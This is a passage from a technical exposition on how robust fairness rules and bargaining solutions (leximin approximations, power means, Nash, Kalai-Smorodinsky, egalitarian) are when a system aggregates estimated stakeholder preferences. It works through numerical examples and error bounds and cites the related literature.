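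But the theorem gives any one group only a limited guarantee. The definition is stable because both H and the equal mixture satisfy it with α = 0.01, even though group 3's error is 0 in one and 0.25 in the other.

### Three ways to ignore small differences

In *Leximax Approximations and Representative Cohort Selection*, Henzinger, Peale and colleagues (2022) look for approximations to leximin (which they call *leximax*) that are easier to interpret. They start from the fact that an outcome is leximin exactly when every alternative that raises the utility at some rank, counting from the worst off, lowers it at a worse-off rank.

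In the *ε-tradeoff* version, an option passes if every alternative that raises utility at some rank by more than ε also lowers utility, even slightly, at a worse-off rank. The exact leximin option always passes, so at least one option passes whenever an exact leximin option exists. The *ε-recursive* version works step by step like the definition of Diana and colleagues, but each step applies the same slack, of at most ε, to every option. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the two versions accept exactly the same options.

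Neither survives noise. Take a tolerance of ε = 0.05 and three options worth (0.1, 0.2), (0.1005, 0.8) and (0.15, 0.2) to two stakeholders. The first option fails because the second is better for both. But an error of 0.001, a fiftieth of the tolerance, can lower the 0.1005 to 0.0995. Switching from the first option to the second then seems to hurt the worst-off stakeholder, so the first option passes, even though switching would harm nobody and give the other stakeholder 0.6 more.

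A natural repair is to require that the loss at the worse-off rank also be large. If an option passes on the estimates when gains count above ε − 2δ and losses must exceed 2δ, then it passes the ε-tradeoff test under the truth. The proof is the usual one, since errors can change each difference by at most 2δ. But sometimes no option passes. With both thresholds at 0.02, consider this menu:

| Option | Stakeholder 1 | Stakeholder 2 |
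| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 0.62 |
| b | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| c | 0.02 | 0.54 |
| d | 0.03 | 0.50 |

In moving from d to c, from c to b, or from b to a, stakeholder 2 gains 0.04 and stakeholder 1 loses only 0.01, so d, c and b all fail. In moving from a to d, the worst-off stakeholder gains 0.03, so a fails too. The small-loss test had the same problem with cycles, but two stakeholders are enough to cause it here, rather than three, because a gain to the worst off counts however much the other loses.

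The *ε-significant* version uses a slack of exactly ε at every step. On this menu with ε = 0.02, the first step keeps b, c and d, and the second keeps only b. Some option always passes on a finite menu, but it need not be the exact leximin option, which here is d, because this version is designed to disregard differences too small to matter.

An option that is ε-significant under the estimated preferences is also significant under the true ones, but the slack at each step may vary from option to option between ε − 2δ and ε + 2δ. Henzinger and colleagues state this lemma for ε-tradeoff options, but their proof is for ε-significant ones. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, the slack is between 0.03 and 0.07, so the worst-off stakeholder is at most 0.07 below the best achievable minimum.

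| Version | Does some option always pass? | What passing under the estimates implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ε-tradeoff, or equivalently ε-recursive | Yes | It may fail under the truth |
| Tradeoff with thresholds ε − 2δ and 2δ | No | It passes the ε-tradeoff test under the truth |
| ε-significant | Yes | It passes with slacks from ε − 2δ to ε + 2δ |

Even the ε-significant version has a sharp cutoff. In the example with 0.1005 and 0.0995, the first step keeps options whose minimum is at least 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.1. The first option passes, but the error pushes the second just below this limit, so the rule still ignores the same gain of 0.6. A fixed tolerance protects options that nearly tie for the best minimum, but options near the cutoff are as sensitive to error as exact ties were without the tolerance.

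### Percentage errors and approximate solvers

Hartman and colleagues generalize the ε-tradeoff test to errors that are partly proportional. Let r be an accuracy factor of at most 1. An option x fails if, for some k, an alternative y is at least as good as x at every rank below the k-th and y's k-th lowest utility exceeds (x's k-th lowest utility + ε)/r. With r = 1, this is the ε-tradeoff test. Any option that passes gives the worst-off stakeholder at least r times the best achievable minimum, less ε.

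They illustrate it with three options whose sorted utilities are (1, 10, 15), (1, 40, 60) and (2, 20, 30). With r = 0.5 and ε = 0, the second and third options pass. The second gives the worst-off stakeholder half the best possible minimum, which the test allows, and makes up for it with 40 at the next rank. The first fails because its minimum is also 1 but it gives only 10 at the next rank, where 40 was available.

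They also show how inaccuracy accumulates when each step is solved only approximately. If the solver reaches at least r times the optimum minus ε at every step, the final option passes with accuracy factor r²/(1 − r + r²) and additive error ε/(1 − r + r²). The factor is 0.89 when r = 0.9 and ε = 0, and the additive error stays at ε when r = 1. Unlike the 2ℓβ of Diana and colleagues, neither the factor nor the additive error depends on the number of stakeholders. However, the theorem assumes that the utilities are correct and only the optimization is inexact, so the example with the 0.001 error still applies.

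If the system may choose at random, finding a leximin outcome can also be reduced to maximizing the weighted sums of the previous section. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2025) shows that a method for maximizing any nonnegative weighted sum of utilities to within a factor r can be used to construct a lottery whose expected utilities are approximately leximin, with the same factor. The lottery is fair only in expectation, so someone may still end up with very little after the draw.

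The paper compares several definitions of approximate leximin on a menu with sorted utilities (10, 10, 100), (9, 9, 90), (9, 50, 50) and (8, 1000, 1000). With a factor of 0.9, the definitions disagree about (9, 9, 90) and (9, 50, 50), but all of them reject (8, 1000, 1000). A loss of 1 to the worst off is acceptable, but a loss of 2 is ruled out even if each of the others gains about 1,000. Approximation therefore allows a small loss to the worst off, but their priority is still absolute beyond that limit.

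### Adding a little of the average

A compromise that is continuous and strongly Paretian has to give up Hammond equity. The simplest adds a small multiple of the average to the minimum:

W = lowest utility + λ × average utility, with λ > 0.

Let W be the minimum utility plus λ times the average. If y dominates x, y's minimum is no lower and its average is higher, so W satisfies strong Pareto. W changes by at most 1 + λ times the largest change in any utility. If each utility estimate is off by at most δ, choosing the option with the highest estimated W therefore loses at most 2(1 + λ)δ in welfare. W violates Hammond equity when the gain to the worst off is tiny. For example, with two people and λ = 0.1, W ranks (0, 1) above (1/k, 2/k) once k exceeds 23.

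How well this protects better-off stakeholders from errors depends on λ. Suppose the system maximizes W on the estimates, and some alternative would harm nobody and give one of the n stakeholders g more. Its true W is higher by at least λg/n, and the welfare loss is at most 2(1 + λ)δ, so

g ≤ 2n(1 + 1/λ)δ.

The bound is tight. Let x give everyone 0, and let y give one person g and everyone else 0. If the estimates are δ too high throughout for x and δ too low throughout for y, the two tie when g reaches the bound. With ten stakeholders, δ = 0.01 and utilities between 0 and 1, the choice of λ has these effects:

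| λ | Most the worst off can give up, with exact utilities | One person's gain that offsets a loss of 0.01 to the worst off | Bound on the gain that errors can hide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 0.082 | 1.01 | 2.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.0089 | 10.01 | 20.2 |

The closer the rule comes to maximin, the less it protects everyone else. At λ = 0.1, the bound on the gains that errors can hide exceeds the largest possible gain, so it excludes nothing. Lowering the bound to 0.2, its value for an equally weighted sum, would require estimates 11 times as accurate. At λ = 1, errors can hide gains only twice as large as under the sum, and a unit for the worst off counts 11 times as much as a unit for anyone else. But with a λ that large, gains to many people can outweigh a substantial loss to the worst off. For example, the rule ranks giving one person 0 and the other nine 1 above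 giving all ten 0.44.

### Power means and exponential weights

Power means approach maximin more smoothly. The power mean with exponent p raises each utility to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. An exponent of 1 gives the average, the limit as p approaches 0 is the geometric mean, and lower exponents give more weight to low utilities. For n people and negative p, the mean lies between the minimum and n^(−1/p) times the minimum. *Repeated Bilateral Trade* (2026) proves this for a buyer and a seller, and the same argument works for any n. With p = −10, the mean is at most 7% above the minimum for two people, but up to 58% above it for 100. Keeping it within 7% for 100 people takes an exponent of about −66.

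With exponents of zero or below, strong Pareto holds only if all utilities are positive. A single zero utility makes the mean zero, so (0, 0) and (0, 1) tie. Exponents between 0 and 1 avoid this, but they are far from maximin.

For negative exponents, the constant L is n^(1/|p|), even if utilities can reach zero. With ten stakeholders and δ = 0.01, the welfare loss is at most 0.2 for p = −1 and 0.025 for p = −10. By this measure, more aversion to inequality makes the rule more robust. But one person can lose a lot even when the loss in the mean is small. Suppose option A is worth (0.1, 0.2) and option B is worth (0.1, 1). The middle column shows how far the system must overestimate the first stakeholder's utility under A before A looks as good as B. The last column shows what the second stakeholder would need, starting from A, to offset a loss of 0.01 to the first.

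| Exponent p | Error that hides the gain of 0.8 | Utility the second stakeholder would need |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.21 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| −1 | 0.067 | 0.26 |
| −2 | 0.015 | 0.80 |
| −5 | 0.0006 | No amount is enough |
| −10 | 0.00001 | No amount is enough |

With estimates accurate to 0.01, the rule reliably picks B at p = −1 but not at p = −5, although the formula still satisfies strong Pareto for positive utilities. A rule can therefore be continuous and strongly Paretian in theory but behave like maximin at any realistic level of accuracy.

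Such rules need not approach plain maximin as inequality aversion becomes extreme. *Extreme inequality aversion without separability* credits Hammond, Meyer and Lambert with formally linking extreme aversion to leximin for social preferences of the expected-utility type. Without that structure, the limit is a broader class of rankings that put the worst off first.

Abernethy and colleagues study a related rule that minimizes the sum of exp(−c u_i) and approaches leximin as c grows. It ranks options as the Kolm family does, so it is strongly Paretian even at zero, and in Kolm form it has L = 1. They prove that the lowest and second-lowest utilities are never more than (ln n)/c below their leximin values, but the third-lowest can stay far below even when c is very large. For example, leximin ranks (0.001, 0.001, 1) above (0, 2/3, 2/3), while the exponential rule ranks the second option higher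 until c reaches about 690. Many people would agree with the exponential rule's ranking here, since choosing the second option gains the second person almost 0.67, while the first loses only 0.001 and the third loses 0.33 but still has 0.67.

This rule can guarantee the worst off a great deal only by giving their gains extreme weight. Under the bound, keeping the lowest of ten utilities within 0.1 of the best achievable minimum requires c = 23. A small gain to someone at 0 then counts about ten billion times as much as the same gain to someone at 1. Maximizing the minimum plus 0.1 times the average gives the worst off the same guarantee with a ratio of 101.

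That rule gives no priority to the second-worst-off stakeholder. Weights that decline from the worst off to the best off do, and they have a similar bound. If the weights are positive and sum to 1, a change that harms nobody can bring a hidden gain of at most 2δ divided by the smallest weight. For ten stakeholders with weights proportional to 10, 9, and so on down to 1, the bound is 1.1 when δ = 0.01. The smallest of n weights can't exceed 1/n, so equal weights give the lowest bound, 2nδ, and any extra weight on the worst off raises it.

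## Bargaining solutions: Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian

Weighted sums and maximin both need a common scale for everyone's utility, which choice data don't provide. Bargaining theory instead takes what each stakeholder would get if the group failed to agree as a baseline, and studies how to divide the gains from agreeing. The best-known solution, which John Nash proposed in 1950, withstands small errors well when everyone has a fair amount to gain, but becomes unreliable when someone has almost nothing to gain.

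### Four ways to divide the gains

A *bargaining problem* consists of a *feasible set* and a *disagreement point* d. The feasible set contains every list of utilities that the available options, or lotteries over them, can produce. The disagreement point lists each stakeholder's utility if there is no agreement. Stakeholder i's gain from an option is u_i − d_i, and their *ideal gain* b_i is the largest gain they could get without pushing anyone below the disagreement point. The feasible set is closed, bounded and convex, and at least one option in it is strictly better than d for everyone. It also satisfies free disposal, meaning that the group can always lower one person's utility, down to d_i, without affecting the others.

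Driesen (2016), in *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions*, states the main solutions for any number of parties.

| Solution | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Nash | Maximize the product (u₁ − d₁)(u₂ − d₂)…(u_n − d_n) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | Give everyone the same fraction β of their ideal gain, so u_i = d_i + βb_i, with β as large as possible |
| Egalitarian | Give everyone the same gain t, so u_i = d_i + t, with t as large as possible |
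| Lexicographic egalitarian | Apply leximin to the gains |

Nash derived his product rule from four axioms, and it is the only rule that satisfies all of them. The solution must be Pareto optimal, treat people alike when the problem is symmetric between them, and not depend on the zero or unit of anyone's utility. It must also satisfy *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, which means that removing options that weren't chosen doesn't change the choice.

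The last axiom is the controversial one. Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, give an example in which the feasible set grows and the Nash solution moves from (0.7, 0.7) to (0.8, 0.65), so the second party ends up worse off even though more outcomes are possible. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced the axiom with *individual monotonicity*, which requires that the second party not end up worse off if an expansion raises the most it could get at every utility level of the first. With two parties, only the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution satisfies this axiom and Nash's first three.

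Under the egalitarian solution, expanding the feasible set never harms anyone. But the solution requires people's gains to be measured in comparable units, and it guarantees only weak Pareto optimality. The lexicographic version restores strong Pareto optimality by raising everyone's gain equally until someone's gain can't rise further, then fixing that person's gain and continuing with the rest.

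The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions don't depend on the units of each person's utility, which is an advantage for a system that learns from comparisons. If Ben's estimated utilities, including his disagreement utility, are all twice too large, each solution still gives the same option as it would with the correct values.

### One wrong number in a rectangle

Let the disagreement point be (0, 0), and let the options be worth (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2). With lotteries, the true feasible set is the rectangle u₁ ≤ 1, u₂ ≤ 2. Suppose the system overestimates one number by 0.02 and puts the second option at (1.02, 0). The right-hand edge of the estimated set then runs from (1, 2) to (1.02, 0), so it leans slightly outward at the bottom.

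| Solution | Under the truth | Under the estimates | True utilities of the second choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nash | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | (1, 2) | (1.00, 1.96) | (1, 1.96) |
| Egalitarian | (1, 1) | (1.01, 1.01) | (1, 1.01) |
| Lexicographic egalitarian | (1, 2) | (1.01, 1.01) | (1, 1.01) |

The Nash solution stays at (1, 2). Moving down the edge from there gives stakeholder 1 only 0.01 for each unit stakeholder 2 loses, so the product of their utilities falls. A small move would raise the product only if stakeholder 1's percentage gain exceeded stakeholder 2's percentage loss. For that to happen, the estimated bottom corner would have to lie beyond (2, 0), an error of more than 1.

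The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves because the error raises stakeholder 1's estimated ideal gain from 1 to 1.02. Both stakeholders can get their ideal gains together in the true rectangle but not in the estimated set, where the solution gives each about 98% of theirs.

The egalitarian solution is the point where the diagonal u₁ = u₂ meets the edge of the feasible set, which the error has moved outward by about 0.01. The solution was inefficient even before the error, because stakeholder 2 could have had another unit without stakeholder 1 losing anything.

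With the true utilities, the lexicographic version avoids this waste. It raises both stakeholders to (1, 1), where stakeholder 1 can't rise further, and then raises stakeholder 2 to 2. With the estimated utilities, raising stakeholder 2 appears to lower stakeholder 1's utility by about 0.01, so the rule stays on the diagonal and stakeholder 2 loses 0.99. An arbitrarily small apparent reduction has nearly the same effect, for the same reason that strong Pareto optimality and leximin fail.

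Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky agree on the rectangle, but not on every feasible set. *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem* (Steinerberger, 2026) identifies the two-party problem on which they disagree most, with the disagreement point at (0, 0) and both ideal gains equal to 1. Its feasible set has corners at (0, 0), (1, 0), (1/2, 1) and (0, 1). Nash picks (1/2, 1) and Kalai-Smorodinsky picks (2/3, 2/3), a distance of √5/6, or about 0.37. The choice between the two solutions can therefore matter more than a modest estimation error.

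Steinerberger also shows that small errors can move the point that maximizes the sum much further than the Nash point. If the frontier runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.01), the sum is largest at (1, 0.01), and the Nash point is about (0.505, 0.5). Errors of 0.01 can make the frontier appear to run from (0.01, 1) to (1, 0). The sum is then largest at (0.01, 1), while the Nash point moves only to (0.5, 0.505).

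### What the continuity theorems cover

The *Hausdorff distance* is the standard measure of how close two feasible sets are. It is the smallest r such that every point of each set lies within r of some point of the other. If the distance between two points is the largest gap in any one person's utility, and the estimates are within δ for every option, then the Hausdorff distance between the true and estimated sets is at most δ.

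*Continuity of bargaining solutions* (Jansen and Tijs, 1983) studies upper semicontinuous solutions and lower semicontinuous "weak solutions", mainly for problems with a compact (closed and bounded) feasible set. *Risk Sensitivity, Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives and Continuity of Bargaining Solutions* (De Koster, Peters and colleagues, 1983) reports a theorem from a 1980 version of that work, for two-party problems with a compact convex feasible set and some point strictly better than disagreement for both parties. If the feasible sets converge in Hausdorff distance and the disagreement points converge, the Nash solutions also converge. The same holds for weighted versions that maximize (u₁ − d₁)^t (u₂ − d₂)^(1−t), for any t strictly between 0 and 1.

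At t = 0 the result fails. The rule then picks the Pareto optimal point that is best for stakeholder 2, which in the rectangle is (1, 2). If the top edge appears to run from (0, 2.02) to (1, 2), the rule picks (0, 2.02) instead, and stakeholder 1's utility falls from 1 to 0. De Koster and colleagues prove that, if nobody may end up below the disagreement point, these two corner rules and the weighted Nash solutions are the only ones that satisfy Nash's axioms without symmetry. Requiring continuity as well excludes the two corner rules.

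A tiny positive weight makes the solution continuous but not much safer at realistic accuracy. With t = 0.001, the same error of 0.02 moves stakeholder 1 from 1 to about 0.10.

*Continuity Properties of Bargaining Solutions* (Salonen, 1996) compares Pareto, Hausdorff and Kuratowski continuity, and gives a characterization of the Nash solution in which Kuratowski continuity plays a major role. Sets converge in Kuratowski's sense if every point of the limit set is a limit of points chosen one from each set, and no subsequence of points chosen this way converges to a point outside the limit set. This is the same as Hausdorff convergence for closed sets within a fixed bounded region, but the two can differ when utilities are unbounded. Suppose two people can transfer utility without limit, and the system estimates the exchange rate as 1.01 instead of 1. The distance between the true frontier,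 u₁ + u₂ = 1, and the estimated one, u₁ + 1.01u₂ = 1, grows without bound, so their Hausdorff distance is infinite, as it is for any estimated rate other than 1. But as the estimated rate approaches 1, the estimated frontiers converge to the true one in Kuratowski's sense. Kuratowski continuity is therefore more demanding than Hausdorff continuity, and the Nash solution has it. With disagreement at (0, 0), the error in the exchange rate moves the Nash solution only from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.495).

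Pareto continuity, as usually defined, is less demanding because it applies only when the sets of Pareto optimal points also converge. In the rectangle example they don't, because the true set has only one strongly Pareto optimal point, (1, 2), while the whole leaning edge of the estimated set is strongly Pareto optimal. The lexicographic solution's jump therefore doesn't violate Pareto continuity, so Pareto continuity is a poor test for a system working from noisy estimates.

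Several characterizations assume continuity. Thomson (2020), in *Reconciling Consistency and Continuity*, revisits one in which, given the other axioms, the Nash solution is the only rule whose outcome stays the same after some parties leave with their assigned payoffs. He finds that a weaker form of continuity than Hausdorff's is enough. Salonen (1998), in *Egalitarian Solutions for N-Person Bargaining Games*, uses Kuratowski continuity to characterize a family of egalitarian solutions.

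Carvalho's (2021) *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity* identifies when a continuity axiom is needed for solutions that divide gains in fixed proportions, of which the egalitarian solution is the equal case. When the frontier is never parallel to an axis, continuity follows from the other axioms. Weak and strong Pareto optimality coincide in these problems, so the egalitarian solution and its lexicographic version do too. For sets like the rectangle, continuity doesn't follow. Carvalho gives a rule that satisfies the other axioms but divides gains in one proportion if a certain point on the right-hand edge is feasible and in another if it isn't. With proportions of 1 to 0.8 and 1 to 0.5, this rule picks (1, 0.8) in the true rectangle and about (1.01, 0.51) in the estimated set.

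The egalitarian solution has the simplest bound. Its common gain t is the highest minimum gain available, so if d is known exactly, t changes by at most δ.

### Kalai-Smorodinsky with three or more stakeholders

With two stakeholders, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is always Pareto efficient. Suppose stakeholder 2 could gain without stakeholder 1 losing. Then stakeholder 1 must already have their ideal gain, since otherwise a lottery could make both better off and β wouldn't be as large as possible. But the solution gives both stakeholders the same fraction of their ideal gains, so stakeholder 2 must also have their ideal gain, which contradicts the assumption that they could gain more.

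This argument fails with three stakeholders. Suppose a prize can go to stakeholder 1 or stakeholder 2, and stakeholder 3 gets 1 either way. The options are worth (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), the disagreement point is (0, 0, 0), and each stakeholder's ideal gain is 1. Stakeholders 1 and 2 can't both have more than half, so the solution is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), even though (0.5, 0.5, 1) is feasible. *An impossibility result concerning n-person bargaining games* shows that no rule can guarantee efficiency here while keeping the other properties that characterize the solution for two parties. Driesen credits the result to Roth (1979).

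Imai (1983) proposed a lexicographic version that is always strongly Pareto optimal. It applies leximin to the fractions of the ideal gains, so here it would hold stakeholders 1 and 2 at 0.5 and raise stakeholder 3 to 1. Driesen characterizes a family of weighted versions of this rule.

With this repair, small estimation errors can again make the outcome jump. Suppose there is a third option truly worth (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), and all three of its utilities are overestimated by 0.01. It then seems to give everyone 51% of their ideal gain, which is more than any lottery over the other two options can give both stakeholders 1 and 2. Imai's rule therefore picks it, and stakeholder 3 loses 0.5.

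The plain Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is continuous for any number of stakeholders. It maximizes β, the smallest ratio of a stakeholder's gain to their ideal gain. If estimated gains and ideal gains are all within δ of their true values, stakeholder i's ratio is off by at most 2δ/b_i, where b_i is their ideal gain, because no gain exceeds the ideal gain. β therefore moves by at most 2δ/b, where b is the smallest ideal gain. With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.02 if all ideal gains are 1. If the smallest ideal gain is 0.02, the bound is 1, which is uninformative because β always lies between 0 and 1.

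### A square-root bound for the Nash solution

The Nash solution is continuous, but continuity alone doesn't limit how far the solution can move at a given δ. Taking logarithms leads to a bound, because maximizing a product of gains is the same as maximizing the sum of their logarithms.

Let x be the option the Nash solution chooses using the true gains, and x̂ the option it chooses using the estimated gains. Suppose each estimated gain is within δ of the true gain. Suppose also that, at both x and x̂, the true gains are at most R and all gains, true and estimated, are at least m > 0.

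1. Changing a gain by δ changes its logarithm by at most δ/m, and the sum of n logarithms by at most nδ/m. By the general bound on welfare loss, choosing x̂ instead of x lowers the true sum by at most 2nδ/m.
2. Because x is the best point of a convex set, a straight move from x toward x̂ can't raise the sum even at the start. The logarithm also curves downward, with a second derivative of at most −1/R². So if D is the ordinary straight-line distance between the true gains at x and x̂, the move lowers the sum by at least D²/(2R²).
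3. Putting the two together gives D²/(2R²) ≤ 2nδ/m.

Therefore **the true outcome of the estimated Nash choice lies within**

D ≤ 2R√(nδ/m)

With two stakeholders, R = 1, m = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, the Nash solution computed from the estimates is at most 0.4 from the true Nash solution. With δ = 0.0001, the distance is at most 0.04, so making the estimates a hundred times more accurate reduces this upper limit only tenfold.

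The Nash solution can shift in proportion to the square root of the estimation error. Take lotteries over two options, A worth (1, 1) to two stakeholders and B worth (1.1, 0.9). The gains always add up to 2, so their product is largest at A, the true Nash solution. If the estimates are 0.005 too low for both stakeholders under A and 0.005 too high under B, the system chooses B outright. This moves 0.1 from one stakeholder to the other, though the true product falls only from 1 to 0.99. If B is worth (1.01, 0.99) instead, errors of 0.00005 are enough to make the system choose it, so an error 100 times smaller causes a shift of 0.01, which is only 10 times smaller.

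Such a shift is a change in who gets what, and both outcomes are efficient. Errors can also hide pure waste, as in the strong Pareto test, but here Nash offers better protection. Near its chosen point, a small change in gains changes the sum of logarithms by each person's change divided by their gain. The estimated Nash choice therefore also maximizes a weighted sum of the estimated utilities, with weights 1/ĝ_i, where ĝ_i is stakeholder i's estimated gain at that choice. The earlier bound for weighted sums then says that a change that harms nobody gives stakeholder j at most

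2δ ĝ_j (1/ĝ₁ + … + 1/ĝ_n).

When all the gains are equal, this bound is 2nδ, the same as under an equally weighted sum. In the rectangle, with gains of 1 and 2 and δ = 0.02, stakeholder 2 can fall short by at most 0.12. Under the lexicographic egalitarian solution, stakeholder 2 fell short by 0.99.

### When someone has almost nothing to gain

Both bounds divide by the smallest gain. With two stakeholders, R = 1 and δ = 0.001, the distance bound is 0.13 if the smallest gain is 0.5, but 0.89 if it is 0.01.

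The geometric mean is also very sensitive to errors near zero, which adds to the problem. If one of two stakeholders gains 1, estimating the other's gain as 0.01 instead of 0 raises the geometric mean from 0 to 0.1. With ten stakeholders, nine of whom gain 1, the same error raises it to 0.63. Suppose a system without lotteries must choose between gains of (0, 1) and (0.09, 0.09). The true Nash choice is the second, with a geometric mean of 0.09. But if the system estimates the first as (0.01, 1), that option's geometric mean appears to be 0.1, so the system chooses it and stakeholder 1 gains nothing.

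Scale invariance doesn't help, because changing the unit also changes the size of the error. Suppose we shrink the rectangle so that stakeholder 1 can gain at most 0.01 and stakeholder 2 at most 1. The right-hand corners are then worth (0.01, 0) and (0.01, 1), and the second is the Nash solution. If the estimates put them at (0.019, 0) and (0.001, 1), with errors of 0.009, the system picks a lottery between the two that gives stakeholder 2 about 0.53. Stakeholder 2 loses about 0.47, and stakeholder 1 gains nothing. The equivalent errors in the original rectangle would be 0.9.

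**The Nash solution gives everyone at least 1/n of their ideal gain.** This follows from the weighted-sum property. If x is the Nash solution and y is any other feasible point, the ratios of stakeholders' gains at y to their gains at x add up to at most n. When y is stakeholder i's ideal option, i's own ratio is their ideal gain, b_i, divided by their gain at x. No ratio is negative, so i's ratio is at most n and their gain at x is at least b_i/n. With ten stakeholders and ideal gains of 1, the smallest gain is at least 0.1. In small groups, only people with little at stake in the whole decision can end up with a very small gain, and a system can identify them in advance by estimating ideal gains.

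Estimation error barely changes the egalitarian solution in the shrunken rectangle, but the solution gives stakeholder 2 a gain of only 0.01 because it requires all stakeholders to gain equally.

### Errors in the disagreement point

The disagreement point may be harder to estimate than the options, because it describes something that may never have happened. Suppose two stakeholders divide one unit of utility, so that u₁ + u₂ = 1. The Nash solution gives each their disagreement utility plus half of what remains:

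u₁ = d₁ + (1 − d₁ − d₂)/2 = (1 + d₁ − d₂)/2.

An error of η in d₁ therefore moves η/2 from one stakeholder to the other. If the true disagreement point is (0, 0) and the system uses (0.1, 0), the split changes from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.55, 0.45). Kalai-Smorodinsky and the egalitarian solution give the same result on this frontier. If both disagreement utilities are off by η in opposite directions, the shift is η.

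For two stakeholders and any convex feasible set, an error of η in one stakeholder's disagreement utility changes that stakeholder's utility at the Nash solution by at most η/2. The effect on the other stakeholder depends on the exchange rate along the frontier. If stakeholder 2 loses 100 units of utility for each unit stakeholder 1 gains, an error of 0.01 in stakeholder 1's disagreement utility can lower stakeholder 2's utility by half a unit.

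Random errors that favor neither side can still shift the average outcome toward one of them. Kapeller and Steinerberger study a feasible set with u₁ ≤ 1 and u₂ ≤ 1 − u₁/2, and a disagreement point of (0.2, 0.1). The Nash solution is at a corner, (1, 0.5). They then shift the disagreement point by a small distance ε in a random direction. Shifts in favor of stakeholder 1 have no effect, since u₁ is already at its maximum, while shifts in favor of stakeholder 2 move the solution up the slope. On average, stakeholder 1 loses about 0.35ε and stakeholder 2 gains about 0.17ε. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, (0.733, 0.633), is on the slope, away from the corner. Its average shift is proportional to ε², and stakeholder 1 loses 0.115ε². For ε = 0.01, stakeholder 1's average loss is about 0.00001 under Kalai-Smorodinsky and 0.0035 under Nash.

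Kapeller and Steinerberger had deliberate disruption in mind, such as a divorcing spouse who keeps taking small items to court because random rulings help them on average. Stakeholders can also create errors directly. In the one-unit example, someone who overstates their disagreement utility by 0.1 gains 0.05. In *On the Actual Inefficiency of Efficient Negotiation Methods*, Barzanti and Mastroleo (2018) require a negotiation method to be continuous in the starting point and the utilities, so that small errors don't change the outcome much. They still find that a party who knows the other's preferences can manipulate any Pareto efficient method for two parties.

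### When the estimates show no common gain

The continuity theorem that de Koster and colleagues report requires an option that is strictly better than disagreement for both parties, and an estimation error can make such an option appear not to exist. Suppose the only proposal is truly worth (0.01, 1) and the disagreement point is (0, 0). If the system estimates the proposal at (−0.01, 1), it finds no mutual gain and does nothing, so stakeholder 2 misses a gain of 1.

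If the estimates of both the options' utilities and the disagreement point are within δ of the truth, the guarantee for weak Pareto optimality still applies. When no option appears to benefit everyone, no option truly gives everyone a gain of more than 2δ over the disagreement point, though some people may still miss out on much larger gains. The opposite mistake is milder for the person it affects, because an accepted proposal can leave someone below their true disagreement utility by at most 2δ.

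False vetoes are common in larger groups, where the strong Pareto test rules out little for the same reason. If a proposal helps some people a great deal and leaves ten others exactly as well off as before, independent errors will almost always make at least one of the ten appear to lose.

One remedy is to measure gains from a benchmark slightly below the estimated disagreement point. Lowering it by a margin κ for everyone gives "no agreement" a gain of κ, so at least one option always gives everyone a positive gain. In the example, with κ = 0.1, the misestimated proposal has gains of 0.09 and 1.1, a product of 0.099, while no agreement has a product of 0.01. The system accepts the proposal, and no lottery between the two has a higher product.

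Lowering the benchmark may leave someone below their estimated disagreement utility. The 1/n guarantee keeps everyone at least κ/n above the lowered benchmark, so the shortfall is at most κ(1 − 1/n). With two stakeholders, κ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, nobody falls more than 0.05 below the estimate or 0.07 below the truth. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens if the stakeholders disagree. It may be acceptable if the result is only a slightly worse bus timetable, but a person who could walk away from the agreement would have good reason to do so.

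### Finite menus and lotteries

The square-root bound relies on convexity, which a finite menu lacks. If the options give two people gains of (2, 1) and (1, 2), the products tie, and an error of 0.01 in one estimated gain determines which option is chosen. Switching from one option to the other hardly affects the product, but it doubles one person's gain and halves the other's.

Lotteries make the feasible set convex again. The true Nash solution is then a fair coin flip, worth (1.5, 1.5). If the system estimates the first option at (2.01, 1), it chooses that option with probability 0.505, and the true expected utilities are (1.505, 1.495). When the same choice comes up repeatedly, taking turns in these proportions gives nearly the same average utilities without leaving anyone's result to a single draw. For a one-time decision, only the expected utilities are stable, because the result still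 depends on which option the lottery selects.

Not every finite menu needs this. On the earlier menu of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), the Nash rule without lotteries picks the compromise that weighted sums miss. The compromise has a utility product of 16, while the other two options have products of 0. The first option would tie with it only if stakeholder 2's utility for that option were overestimated by 1.6. So a system that can't randomize should check how close the leading products are.

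When options have nearly equal Nash products, a bargaining rule can return more than one of them. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) studies rules of this kind on feasible sets that need not be convex, with upper semicontinuity as the continuity axiom. In one version, an option is dropped only if a single rival beats it under all of several weighted Nash products. Suppose the exponents are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6), and two options are worth (2, 1) and (1, 2.1) to the two parties. The first set of exponents favors the first option and the second set favors the other, so the rule keeps both, and an error of 0.01 in these values doesn't change the result. Nakada and Nakamura show that every such rule includes the choices of some weighted Nash solution. Someone still has to choose among the remaining options, and a small error can still eliminate an option that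 only just survives the comparison.

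## Agreements that no coalition wants to leave: the core, the nucleolus and the Shapley value

The bargaining solutions compare an agreement with what each stakeholder gets if talks fail. But a group of stakeholders may be able to leave and make its own agreement. For example, three towns might share a water plant when any two of them could build one without the third. Game theorists call an agreement stable if no group could do better by leaving. An arbitrarily small error in the estimated preferences can determine whether any agreement appears exactly stable, but it has little effect on how close to stable an agreement can be.

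### Coalitions and the core

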